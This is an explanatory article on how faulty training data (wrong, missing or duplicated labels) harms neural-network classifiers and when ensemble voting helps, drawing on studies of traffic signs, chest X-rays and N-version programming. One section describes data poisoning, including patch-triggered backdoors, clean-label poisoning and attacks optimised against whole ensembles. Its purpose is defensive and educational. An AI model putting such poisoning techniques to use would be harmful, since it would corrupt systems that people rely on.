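# Training data faults and resilient ensembles of machine-learning models

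## Faulty training data and how an ensemble votes

Machine-learning systems that sort things into categories mostly learn from examples that people or software have labelled. The faults in this data include wrong labels, missing or duplicated images and, occasionally, examples planted by an attacker. A model trained on faulty data makes mistakes it would otherwise have avoided. One remedy is an ensemble, a set of separately trained models (its members) whose predictions a voting rule combines into one. The hope is that the faults will not cause all the members to make the same mistakes.

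*Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (Chan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with road signs. The researchers took a public collection of more than 50,000 photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign and gave 30% of the training images a random wrong label. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, correctly classified a test photograph of a 70 km/h speed limit sign after training on the original data, but classified it as a right-curve sign after training on the corrupted data. A car acting on that prediction could slow down suddenly and veer to the right. The researchers then trained seven networks of different designs on the corrupted data. Four still classified the sign correctly, enough to win a majority vote.

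With 50% of the labels wrong, four of the seven networks misclassified the sign. Each of the four predicted a different class, including a right curve and a 20 km/h limit, so no class had a majority. A driving system can respond to such disagreement by alerting the human driver. The correct class still had three votes against one for each of the others, so a rule that picks the most common prediction would have chosen it.

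A single photograph is not evidence about average performance, but it shows that the method depends on mistaken networks making different mistakes. If all four had predicted a right curve, the vote would have gone to the wrong sign and there would have been much less reason for an alarm. In the 2026 doctoral thesis *Building resilient ML applications using ensembles against faulty training data*, Chan finds ensembles the most effective of the techniques examined, but lists incorrect members outvoting correct ones as a remaining obstacle.

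Voting among redundant systems is older than its use in machine learning. In N-version programming, a software engineering technique, developers write several versions of a program from the same specification, run them in parallel and take the majority output as correct. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Lars Kai Hansen and Peter Salamon applied voting to neural networks in their 1990 paper *Neural Network Ensembles*. Training a network is a search for good values of its weights, and searches that start from different random values tend to end with different weights. Hansen and Salamon argued that the resulting networks err on different inputs, which makes their collective decision less likely to be wrong than that of a single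 network. Extra versions are also easier to produce than in conventional software. They require more computation but no additional programming, according to *Building Robust ML Systems against Training Data Faults*, a research overview from the University of British Columbia.

### Three kinds of fault

In supervised classification, a training algorithm receives inputs paired with labels from a fixed list of classes, and it produces a model that predicts the class of new inputs. It does so by adjusting the model to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions depart from the labels it was given:

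average loss = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for input xᵢ, yᵢ is the label in the dataset, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. The formula doesn't include the true class, so if a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", the loss goes down when the model predicts "dog".

A training data fault is any defect in these examples. To study the effects, researchers use fault injection, which means corrupting a chosen share of a clean dataset on purpose. Chan and colleagues built a tool that injects three kinds of fault, and the traffic-sign collection, with 39,209 training images, shows how they differ at a rate of 30%:

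- A mislabelling fault replaces a correct label with a wrong one. The dataset keeps its size, but about 11,763 images now carry the wrong class.
- A removal fault deletes an example together with its label, which leaves about 27,446 images.
- A repetition fault adds a second copy of an example, so the dataset grows to about 50,972 entries, all of them correctly labelled.

Repetition faults can do less damage at a higher rate. Duplicating 10% of the images biases training towards that tenth of the data, whereas duplicating 99% of them is almost the same as training on the whole dataset twice.

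Training data faults arise in ordinary practice. Crowdsourced workers and even panels of experts mislabel images, software that labels data automatically introduces errors, and cleaning scripts can delete large parts of a dataset. *D-semble* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2025) cites audits in which the faulty share of several well-known datasets ranged from about 6% to 70%.

### Where the wrong labels go

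A description of label errors should include which classes they affect as well as how common they are. Researchers record how the errors are spread across classes in a noise transition matrix, which has one row for each true class and one column for each label. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i carries label j, so every row adds up to one.

Under symmetric mislabelling, wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes. If the fault rate is τ and there are c classes, each diagonal entry is 1 − τ and every other entry is τ/(c − 1). Under class-dependent mislabelling, the errors concentrate on classes that people easily confuse. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a dog, which a labeller is more likely to mistake for a cat than for a fish. The two matrices below use invented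 figures for these three classes. If the classes are equally large, 30% of all labels are wrong in both.

| True class | Symmetric: "cat" | Symmetric: "dog" | Symmetric: "fish" | Class-dependent: "cat" | Class-dependent: "dog" | Class-dependent: "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Fish | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

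Out of 100 photographs of cats, symmetric mislabelling leaves 70 labelled "cat" and only 15 labelled "dog", while class-dependent mislabelling leaves 57 labelled "cat" and 42 labelled "dog". The correct label is still the most common in the class-dependent case, but by a much smaller margin, and a model has far more evidence for the wrong answer. The wrong labels are also visually plausible, which is why *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes this kind of mislabelling as harder to learn from. It also creates a problem for an ensemble, because members that misclassify a cat will tend to vote "dog", whereas the alarm in the traffic-sign case depended on wrong votes being spread across different classes.

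Real labels look more like the right-hand side of the table. For *D-semble*, Chan and colleagues estimated a matrix of label confusions for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used software that flags a label when a trained model confidently predicts a different one. The two cells for confusions between cats and dogs hold 385 and 339 images, while the two for cats and automobiles hold 8 and 2.

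Even a class-dependent matrix is a simplification, because it assigns the same error probabilities to every example of a class. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) calls it an approximation of real corruption, useful for finely divided categories such as dog breeds or bird species. But a blurred photograph of a dog is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, reproduced this effect by degrading images step by step and having a pool of classifiers label the results. As the contrast of one dog photograph fell, the fur and snout disappeared and the silhouette came to resemble a black cat. Two popular methods for learning from wrong labels failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not when unreliable labellers made a comparable number of errors,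 so the fault rate alone is a poor guide to how much harm the faults will do.

### Accidents and attacks

Unlike the faults described so far, poisoning is deliberate. An attacker inserts or modifies training samples to change what the model does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attacks by their aim. Some degrade the model's performance overall, most simply by label flipping, which looks much like accidental mislabelling but may require a large share of bad samples. A targeted attack changes the predictions on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack trains the model to respond to a trigger. In the first example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to one class. The classifier then assigned that class to any image bearing the patch.

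Attackers can poison training data without controlling the labels. In clean-label poisoning, an attacker can submit a carefully built file to a malware database and let antivirus software label it. The label is correct, so checking labels will not expose the attack.

NIST lists voting among several models as one mitigation for attacks that degrade a model generally. But an ensemble that resists accidental errors may not resist narrower attacks, because an attacker, unlike random errors, can target samples that mislead many models at once. NIST describes two attacks that do this by optimising their poisoned samples against a whole ensemble. If all the members train on the same patched images, they may all learn the same backdoor and vote for the same wrong label.

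### Making the members differ

An ensemble needs diversity, meaning differences in what its members predict or in the features they use, because seven identical networks would all cast the same vote. The traffic-sign ensemble combined networks with different architectures, which extract different features from the same images and respond differently to the same faults. However, every network was trained on all the wrong labels in the dataset.

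Bagging varies the data instead. Each member trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the full dataset and equal to it in size. Because some examples are drawn more than once, others are not drawn at all. For a dataset of n examples, the chance that a particular one is absent from a given sample is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% when n is large. Bagging therefore varies the mix of faults across members, but any given mislabelled image still reaches about 63% of them on average.

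If the training data is split into disjoint parts, one for each member of the ensemble, an attacker who alters one image can change at most one vote. With 50,000 images and 50 members, each member trains on 1,000 images that no other member sees. But a network trained on a fiftieth of the data is usually much less accurate.

Training each model separately takes a lot of computation, and saving snapshots from a single run avoids most of it. During the run, the training algorithm repeatedly lowers and then raises the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. The network settles into one solution, then moves away and settles into another, and the developer saves a copy each time it settles. These copies may specialise in different features, although they share an architecture, a dataset and part of their training history.

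Boosting trains the members in sequence. Each new member concentrates on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and the final prediction is a weighted vote. This works well when those examples are merely difficult. A mislabelled example also looks difficult, because a good model keeps predicting a different label, and Song and colleagues note that such examples tend to get much higher training weights than correctly labelled ones.

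### Counting the votes

Majority voting chooses a class only if more than half of the members predict it. Plurality voting chooses the class with the most votes, however few those are. With two classes and an odd number of members, the two rules always agree, and all members that are wrong give the same wrong answer. The two rules can disagree when there are more than two classes.

McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, considered eleven program versions with three possible outputs. Suppose five versions give the correct output and the other six split evenly between the two wrong ones. A majority requires six votes, so majority voting declares a failure, while plurality voting returns the correct output. If the votes fall five, five and one, their plurality rule picks one of the two leading outputs at random.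 A random pick makes sense when having no answer is as bad as having a wrong one, but less sense in a car with a driver who can take over, where a failed majority is useful information.

Neither rule accounts for how reliable each member is. McAllister and colleagues simulated five versions that were correct 36%, 52%, 66%, 76% and 82% of the time, failed independently and chose from four possible outputs. Majority voting was correct in 73.5% of cases, less often than the best version alone. Plurality voting was correct in 85.1%.

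Weighted voting addresses the imbalance by multiplying each member's vote by a number that reflects how much the designer trusts that member. A related method adds up the probabilities that members assign to each class, so that their confidence also counts. Suppose two members give "cat" a probability of 0.55 and "dog" 0.45, while a third gives "dog" 0.99 and "cat" 0.01. "Cat" wins the vote by two to one, but "dog" wins on total probability by 1.89 to 1.11. Adding probabilities improves the result only if the confident member's confidence is justified, and training on wrong labels can make a model confidently wrong.

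### Measuring resilience

Resilience here means the ability to keep predicting correctly after training on faulty data. Plain accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly, mixes this up with how good the model was to begin with. Chan and colleagues therefore compare each fault-trained model with a clean-trained model, which has the same architecture but learned from the data before fault injection. Their measure, accuracy delta, is the share of test inputs the clean-trained model got right that the fault-trained model gets wrong:

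accuracy delta = (inputs right before and wrong after) / (inputs right before)

A lower accuracy delta means greater resilience. The paper's example has two models with clean accuracies of 93% and 97%, both of which drop to 90% after training on faulty data. On 1,000 test inputs, the weaker model goes from 930 correct to 900. If it loses 30 correct answers and gains no new ones, its accuracy delta is 30/930, or 3.2%. The stronger model goes from 970 to 900, so it loses at least 70 and its accuracy delta is at least 70/970, or 7.2%. The two models are now equally accurate, but the one that started lower has kept a larger share of its original correct answers.

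Those percentages are minimums, because a fault-trained model can also get some inputs right that its clean-trained counterpart got wrong. If the weaker model gained 20 such inputs, it must have lost 50 others to finish at 900, and its accuracy delta would be 5.4%. In the extreme case, it corrects all 70 of its earlier errors and loses 100 other inputs, for a delta of 10.8%. The stronger model's delta can never exceed 10.3%. Establishing which of the two is more resilient therefore requires comparing predictions input by input, because accuracy before and after is not enough.

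Chan and colleagues evaluate an ensemble only on the test inputs that every member classified correctly when trained on clean data. This removes errors unrelated to the faults but also leaves out the harder inputs. An ensemble's accuracy delta is therefore measured on easier inputs than a single model's, so comparing the two directly favours the ensemble.

Balanced accuracy addresses a separate problem, classes of very different sizes. It is the share of each class that a model recognises correctly, averaged over the classes. On a test set of 900 healthy chest X-rays and 100 that show pneumonia, a model that labels everything healthy has an accuracy of 90%. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, because it recognises all of the healthy X-rays and none of those that show pneumonia. The two measures are equal when all classes in the test set are the same size.

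## Experiments on single models: what corrupted data do

Neural networks usually have many more adjustable weights than training examples, which gives them enough capacity to memorize individual wrong labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks on the result without changing the training settings. A small Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images but only 9.8% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, which has about a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network matched 95.2% of the random labels.

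With the true labels, the small Inception network also fitted its training set perfectly, but it scored between 86% and 89% on test images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the networks' good results on clean data can't be due to an inability to memorise, because if training could only produce simple models, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

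### Patterns first, exceptions later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied the order in which networks learn. They trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the training data) from 100 random starting points. With real labels, the network got many examples right every time and many others wrong every time, which suggests it was using patterns that some examples fit better than others. With random labels, the examples differed much less in difficulty. They then corrupted 20% to 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels.

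This happens because each adjustment to the weights averages the corrections computed from a batch of examples. Early in training, correctly labelled images of a 3 all produce similar corrections, while images of a 3 with random wrong labels produce many different ones, which largely cancel out. The network therefore learns what most 3s have in common and predicts "3" even for those labelled otherwise. Once it fits the correctly labelled images well, their loss is small and they contribute little to further adjustments. Most of the remaining loss comes from the mislabelled images, so later training fits those one at a time. The network may then mislabel new images that resemble them.

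Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured the timing in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a small network on MNIST for 200 epochs under symmetric mislabelling, with ten runs at each fault rate.

| Wrong labels | Mislabelled training images still assigned their true class after 5 epochs | Best test accuracy | Average epoch of best accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
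|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% |

The network had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels by about epoch 11 and half of them by about epoch 20. By the end it had memorised at least 96% of them, and its test accuracy was close to the share of correct labels in the training set. A program that gave each new image the label of the most similar training image would do about as well. With clean labels, accuracy barely fell during 200 epochs of training, from a peak of 98.6% to 98.5% at the end.

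A developer who watches only the training loss will miss the peak in test accuracy. In the runs with 20% to 80% wrong labels, models trained to the end or until the loss levelled off had test accuracy 12 to 66 percentage points lower than at their best epoch. These figures come from one small architecture and artificial errors, although a second dataset, of clothing images, gave similar results under symmetric mislabelling.

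Language models go through the same two phases. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on sums, some of which had wrong answers. One example gave 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473, but the models first learned to answer 5485, which is correct. By training step 4,000, they correctly answered nearly all the sums with wrong training answers, and they switched to the wrong answers only later. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives a theory with the same two phases.

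Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found an exception. When they trained networks on arithmetic with remainders, computing every adjustment from the whole training set instead of a small batch, the networks began to fit the wrong labels before the correct ones. The same thing happened briefly on MNIST with 20% wrong labels. After one epoch, which here means a single adjustment, the network matched 10.8% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. After the second, it matched 5.7% of the wrong labels and 48.1% of the correct ones. The early lead is small, since random guessing would match about 10% of either group. Liu and Lu expect it to shrink or vanish with the small batches normally used.

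They also found that memorisation can hide what a network has learned without erasing it. In the arithmetic networks, the correct rule takes the form of regular waves in the weights. After training with 80% wrong labels, the researchers kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, and test accuracy became nearly perfect. This works because the mathematical form of the solution is known in advance. A more general method, which sorted whole neurons into those that generalise and those that memorise, recovered less accuracy.

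Developers use the order of learning in two ways. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes the small-loss rule, which says that examples whose loss stays low during training probably have correct labels. Many methods for handling wrong labels rely on this rule. Other methods slow memorisation. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, was the most effective of those they tried. It limited how well networks could fit random labels while barely affecting their accuracy on real data.

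*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) compared different networks and concluded that they have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". If so, networks trained on the same faulty data should agree on the shared patterns and differ in many of their mistakes, both of which voting requires.

This is less likely when the wrong labels form a pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes also ran a test in which 40% of the images of each digit were labelled as the next digit up. After one epoch, the network predicted the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images, compared with 0.8% under symmetric mislabelling at the same rate. A network that treated mislabelled and correctly labelled images of a digit alike would be expected to reach 19%, so this one was not yet memorising individual images. It had learned the error as though it were a property of the class, and other networks trained on the same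 labels could learn it too.

### A hundred wrong labels, or one in ten

Two well-known experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much damage wrong labels do. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images to MNIST for every correctly labelled one, and a convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels per correct one, a 101-layer network reached 85%. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, an 18-layer network's top five guesses included the true class for 70% of test images.

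The second experiment is from *The Fault in Our Data Stars* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, to recognise pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. Two physicians had checked every label, and the network reached 90% accuracy. The researchers then mislabelled 10% of the training images, a rate in line with estimates for public medical datasets, and retrained the network. Accuracy fell to 55%, little better than chance. Its errors included labelling a healthy child's X-ray as pneumonia and an X-ray showing pneumonia as normal.

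To create noise, Rolnick and colleagues added random labels and kept all the correct ones, whereas injecting a mislabelling fault replaces a correct label with a wrong one. They found that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones. Some of their random labels were also right by chance. With 100 random labels for each correct one, an average of 11 labels in every 101 were correct, while each of the nine wrong classes had 10. The dataset was large enough for the network to learn from this small difference. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

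Rolnick and colleagues also worked out what happens when batches are very large. With α random labels per correct one and m classes, the average loss on an image approaches

−[log p(true class) + (α/m) × Σ log p(k)] / (1 + α)

where p(k) is the probability that the network gives to class k, and the sum runs over all the classes. The second term is smallest when all classes get the same probability. Random labels therefore make the network less confident but don't favour any particular wrong class. In practice, larger batches made networks more robust, and noisier data called for a lower learning rate. The researchers tried four learning rates at every noise level and kept the best.

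Gish, Silovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks with Mislabeled Training Data*, made a related calculation for two classes. Let p be the probability that an input belongs to class 1, and let γ₁ and γ₀ be the shares of labels flipped from class 1 to class 0 and from class 0 to class 1. The probability that the input carries the label "1" is then

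(1 − γ₁ − γ₀) × p + γ₀

If the two flip rates, γ₁ and γ₀, are equal and below 50%, the probability that an example's recorded label is positive is above one half exactly when p, the probability that its true label is positive, is too. A model that estimated the recorded-label probability perfectly would make the same decisions as one trained on clean data. Real estimates contain errors, and converting the estimates back to p multiplies those errors by 1/(1 − γ₁ − γ₀). This factor is 1.25 when 10% of labels are flipped in each direction and 5 when 40% are. Estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so making up for the flips would take about 1.6 times as much data in the first case and 25 times as much in the second.

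Several differences between the two experiments might explain the gap, but none of them is enough alone:

- **Number of classes and pattern of the noise.** With two classes, every wrong label supports the same wrong answer. If half the labels are wrong, nothing is left to learn, whereas with ten classes and symmetric mislabelling the correct label still leads by 50% to 5.6%. But at a 10% fault rate, the correct X-ray labels outnumbered the wrong ones by nine to one. In the MNIST experiment, the correct class led each wrong class by only 11 to 10. Rolnick and colleagues also tried concentrating the wrong labels on particular classes, and this made little difference until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one.
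- **Dataset size.** The X-ray training set had 5,239 images, about a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, and a smaller set is easier to memorise. But Chan and colleagues found, to their surprise, that networks trained on the X-rays coped well with the removal of up to half the images. A shortage of images would not by itself produce such a collapse.
- **Training length.** *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that a large network's weights must move far from their starting values before it can fit wrong labels, so longer training gives more opportunity to memorise. But full memorisation would not normally be this harmful. If a classifier that is right 90% of the time had 10% of its answers flipped at random, it would still be right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

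The best clue comes from the X-ray study, where Chan and colleagues also applied a version of label smoothing to the same network and the same faulty labels. Label smoothing softens the training target, for example by giving the labelled class a probability of 0.93 instead of 1. The accuracy delta with smoothing was 5%, compared with the minimum of 39% implied by the fall in accuracy from 90% to 55% without it. The faulty dataset therefore still contained enough information to train a fairly accurate classifier, and much of the damage came from the way the network learned from it. Rolnick and colleagues had adjusted their training to the noise by choosing a new learning rate each time. This explanation is an inference, because neither study varied size, class count, noise pattern and training procedure separately.

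### Which networks lost most

The traffic-sign ensemble came from a larger study in which Chan and colleagues tested twelve network designs, seven on each of three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs). They mislabelled or removed 10% to 80% of the training data, or duplicated 10% to 50%, and ran each configuration 20 times. The table shows the accuracy of the best single network in each condition, which may not be the same network throughout.

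| Training data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injected faults | 99.0% | 92.8% | 94.7% |
| 30% duplicated | 99.0% | 84.6% | 93.2% |
| 30% removed | 97.1% | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| 30% mislabelled | 95.3% | 72.7% | 89.0% |

The same fault rate lowered the best network's score by about 4 points on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. Chan and colleagues consider CIFAR-10 harder because its classes mix animals with vehicles.

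Clean accuracy did not predict resilience well. On CIFAR-10, the deep networks VGG16, ResNet18 and MobileNet had higher accuracy deltas under mislabelling and removal than the shallower ConvNet and DeconvNet. VGG16 had a clean accuracy of 90.4% and ConvNet 84.8%, yet ConvNet kept a larger share of its correct predictions. MobileNet and DeconvNet had clean accuracies within about 0.2 percentage points of each other, but MobileNet had the higher accuracy deltas.

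On the traffic signs, shallower networks were also generally more resilient, but VGG16, the most accurate network, was among the three most resilient on average. The recurrent network, which processes an image as a sequence, had the lowest clean accuracy on the signs (71.5%) and was generally the least resilient.

Chan and colleagues suggest that deep networks are more prone to overfitting, which means fitting peculiarities of the training data that don't carry over to new images. For the recurrent network, they blame its feedback loops. They tested neither explanation. The twelve designs differ in many ways besides depth, so comparing them can't show that depth was the cause.

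Other studies instead suggest that larger networks cope better with corrupted data. Rolnick and colleagues found larger networks more robust. On MNIST, with 100 random labels per correct one, their simplest network reached 40% accuracy and their convolutional network reached 91%. They compared accuracy instead of accuracy delta, retuned the learning rate and kept every correct label, any of which could favour large networks. Arpit and colleagues found that noisy versions of MNIST needed a larger network than clean MNIST did. They suggest that spare capacity lets a network store exceptions without disturbing what it has learned about the rest. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, however, they saw no relationship between size and accuracy. Liu and Lu found that, with suitable training settings, enlarging a network that could already fit every label improved its results on new data or at least did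 no harm.

### Why missing and duplicated examples usually do less harm

A mislabelling fault removes a correct example and adds a wrong one. A removal fault only removes the correct example, so at the same rate, mislabelling should usually be worse. In the 2022 study, every network tested on the traffic signs had a lower accuracy delta under removal than under mislabelling. The best-network figures in the table break this pattern, with 86.4% after removal and 89.0% after mislabelling, but they don't cover the other six networks.

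In the 2022 study, adding removal or repetition faults to mislabelled data did not significantly change the accuracy delta compared with mislabelling alone.

Duplicates introduce no false labels and remove no information. As expected, a higher duplication rate sometimes did less harm. In some runs, duplicating 30% of the data did more damage than duplicating 50%, most visibly in ResNet models. These models have connections that let signals skip layers. Chan and colleagues suggest that the skips may bypass a small number of overfitted layers, though this is also conjecture.

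### Which classes lost most

The researchers also checked whether faults do the most damage in classes where networks already make many errors. Before fault injection, the CIFAR-10 networks made the most errors on birds, cats, deer and dogs. To measure the effect of removing 30% of the training data, the researchers looked only at test images that all seven networks had classified correctly when trained on clean data. Cats were the least resilient class, while dogs were quite resilient. On the traffic signs, two of the four classes least resilient to 30% mislabelling were among the six with the most errors beforehand.

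Chan and colleagues conclude that a class's resilience is independent of its clean accuracy. That seems too strong given the overlap between the traffic-sign lists, and their selection of images may explain part of the result. They left out the harder images, most of which came from the classes with the most errors, so the dog images that remained may have been easy ones.

The faults were injected at random across all the classes, so a higher fault rate can't explain the cats' losses. After the removals, the networks' combined vote most often mistook cats for dogs or frogs. Chan and colleagues suggest adding training examples that help distinguish cats from those two classes, but did not test this.

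## When voting should help: the arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that an ensemble has seven members, that each classifies 70% of inputs correctly, and that their errors are independent, so that a member is no more likely to be wrong about an input when another member is wrong about it. If each of n members is right with probability p, the probability that exactly k of them are right is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

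where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing k members out of n. A majority of seven needs at least four correct votes, so its accuracy is the sum of four such terms. The last column repeats the sum for members that are right only 40% of the time.

| Correct votes | Ways to choose them | Probability if members are 70% accurate | Probability if members are 40% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 22.7% | 19.4% |
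| 5 | 21 | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| 6 | 7 | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 1 | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Correct majority | | 87.4% | 29.0% |

Voting among the better members cuts the error rate from 30% to 12.6%. Voting among the weaker members lowers accuracy below a single member's 40%. An accuracy of 70% is realistic for a network trained on faulty data, since the best single network in Chan and colleagues' experiments scored 72.7% on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong.

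The French mathematician Condorcet published the underlying theorem in 1785, with juries in mind. It concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, if the members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability of a correct decision rises with the size of the group and approaches one. If each is more likely to be wrong, the probability falls towards zero.

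### Scattered wrong votes

With more than two classes, a member can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. Suppose that seven members, each correct 40% of the time, choose among ten classes and spread their wrong votes evenly over the other nine. Each member then votes for any given wrong class only 6.7% of the time, and the correct class can win a plurality with three votes or even two. Three correct votes win outright unless at least three of the four wrong votes fall on the same class, which happens 4.5% of the time. Two correct votes win outright if the five wrong votes all go to different classes, which happens 25.6% of the time. Altogether, the correct class wins outright in 63.4% of cases, or wins in 72.0% if the rule breaks ties at random. If all the wrong votes went to one class, the correct class would again win in only 29.0% of cases.

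List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to cover this situation. They proved that the correct option is the likeliest plurality winner if each voter is more likely to choose it than any single wrong option, and that its chance of winning approaches certainty as independent voters are added. Their calculations show how much depends on the strongest wrong option:

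| Chance of voting for the correct option | Chance of voting for each wrong option | Correct option wins, 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35%, 25% | 41.0% | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| 40% | 30%, 20%, 10% | 51.2% | 77.0% | 87.3% |
| 35% | 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 50.6% | 88.3% | 97.4% |

The voters in the last row are the least accurate, but large groups of them do best because the correct option leads its nearest rival by 15 percentage points, compared with 5 or 10 in the other rows. Symmetric mislabelling should split votes roughly as in the last row, and confusion between two similar classes should split them roughly as in the first. Ensembles of neural networks rarely have 101 members, so a small lead helps them only a little.

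### Inputs that are hard for every member

All these figures hold only if the members err independently. Suppose instead that all seven 70% members give the same answer on half of the inputs and err independently on the other half. On the first half, the vote is no better than one member. The ensemble's accuracy is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 87.4%, or 78.7%, so voting gains half as much as it would if all errors were independent. Extra members would improve accuracy only on the second half, so the total could never exceed 85%.

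Separate training does not guarantee independent errors. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why with a model of N-version programming, the software counterpart of an ensemble. They imagined a large population of programmers and defined θ(x) as the share whose programs would fail on input x. For neural networks, θ(x) would be the share of training runs that produce a network that gets x wrong.

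For any particular input, two programs drawn at random from the population fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of this quantity over all inputs:

average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The first term on the right is what independence would predict. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails 26% of the time (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6²), compared with 25% if they were independent. When one coin lands tails, the second condition is more likely to be in effect, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. Similarly,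 one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard.

The effect on a vote can be much larger than one percentage point. Throughout the table below, members average 70% accuracy, and half of the inputs are harder than the other half. For any given input, the members err independently.

| Member accuracy on easy inputs | On hard inputs | Majority of 7 | Majority of a very large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
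| 70% | 70% | 87.4% | 100% |
| 80% | 60% | 83.8% | 100% |
| 90% | 50% | 74.9% | 75% |
| 95% | 45% | 69.6% | 50% |

In the last row, the vote is slightly worse than a single member, and adding members makes it worse. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in their model. On inputs where θ(x) is above one half, most programs fail, so a larger ensemble is more likely to return the wrong output. If no input causes more than half of the population to fail, voting is better on average than relying on one program.

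Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much the independence assumption could lead an engineer to underestimate the number of versions needed. In one example, a program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and the target was fewer than one failure in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen were needed with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. They had to invent the pattern of difficulty because nobody had yet measured one.

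### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson published the best-known measurement a year later. They had 27 students at two American universities separately write the same program, which used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

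The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The common faults turned up in programs from both universities, so shared teaching was not an obvious explanation.

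About half of the faults involved more than one program. The outcome of a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, whatever the cause, and a shared fault did not always make them do so. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but the fault made two or more of them fail together only eight times. Other students checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot the case in which the angle is 180 degrees. One such program failed on 37 inputs for this reason, and another failed on all 37 too.

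Some engineers took the experiment as a reason to abandon N-version programming. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out, however, that in the same data, all the three-program votes that could be formed from the 27 programs were on average about ten times more reliable than a single program. But some of these trios were considerably less reliable than some of the individual programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

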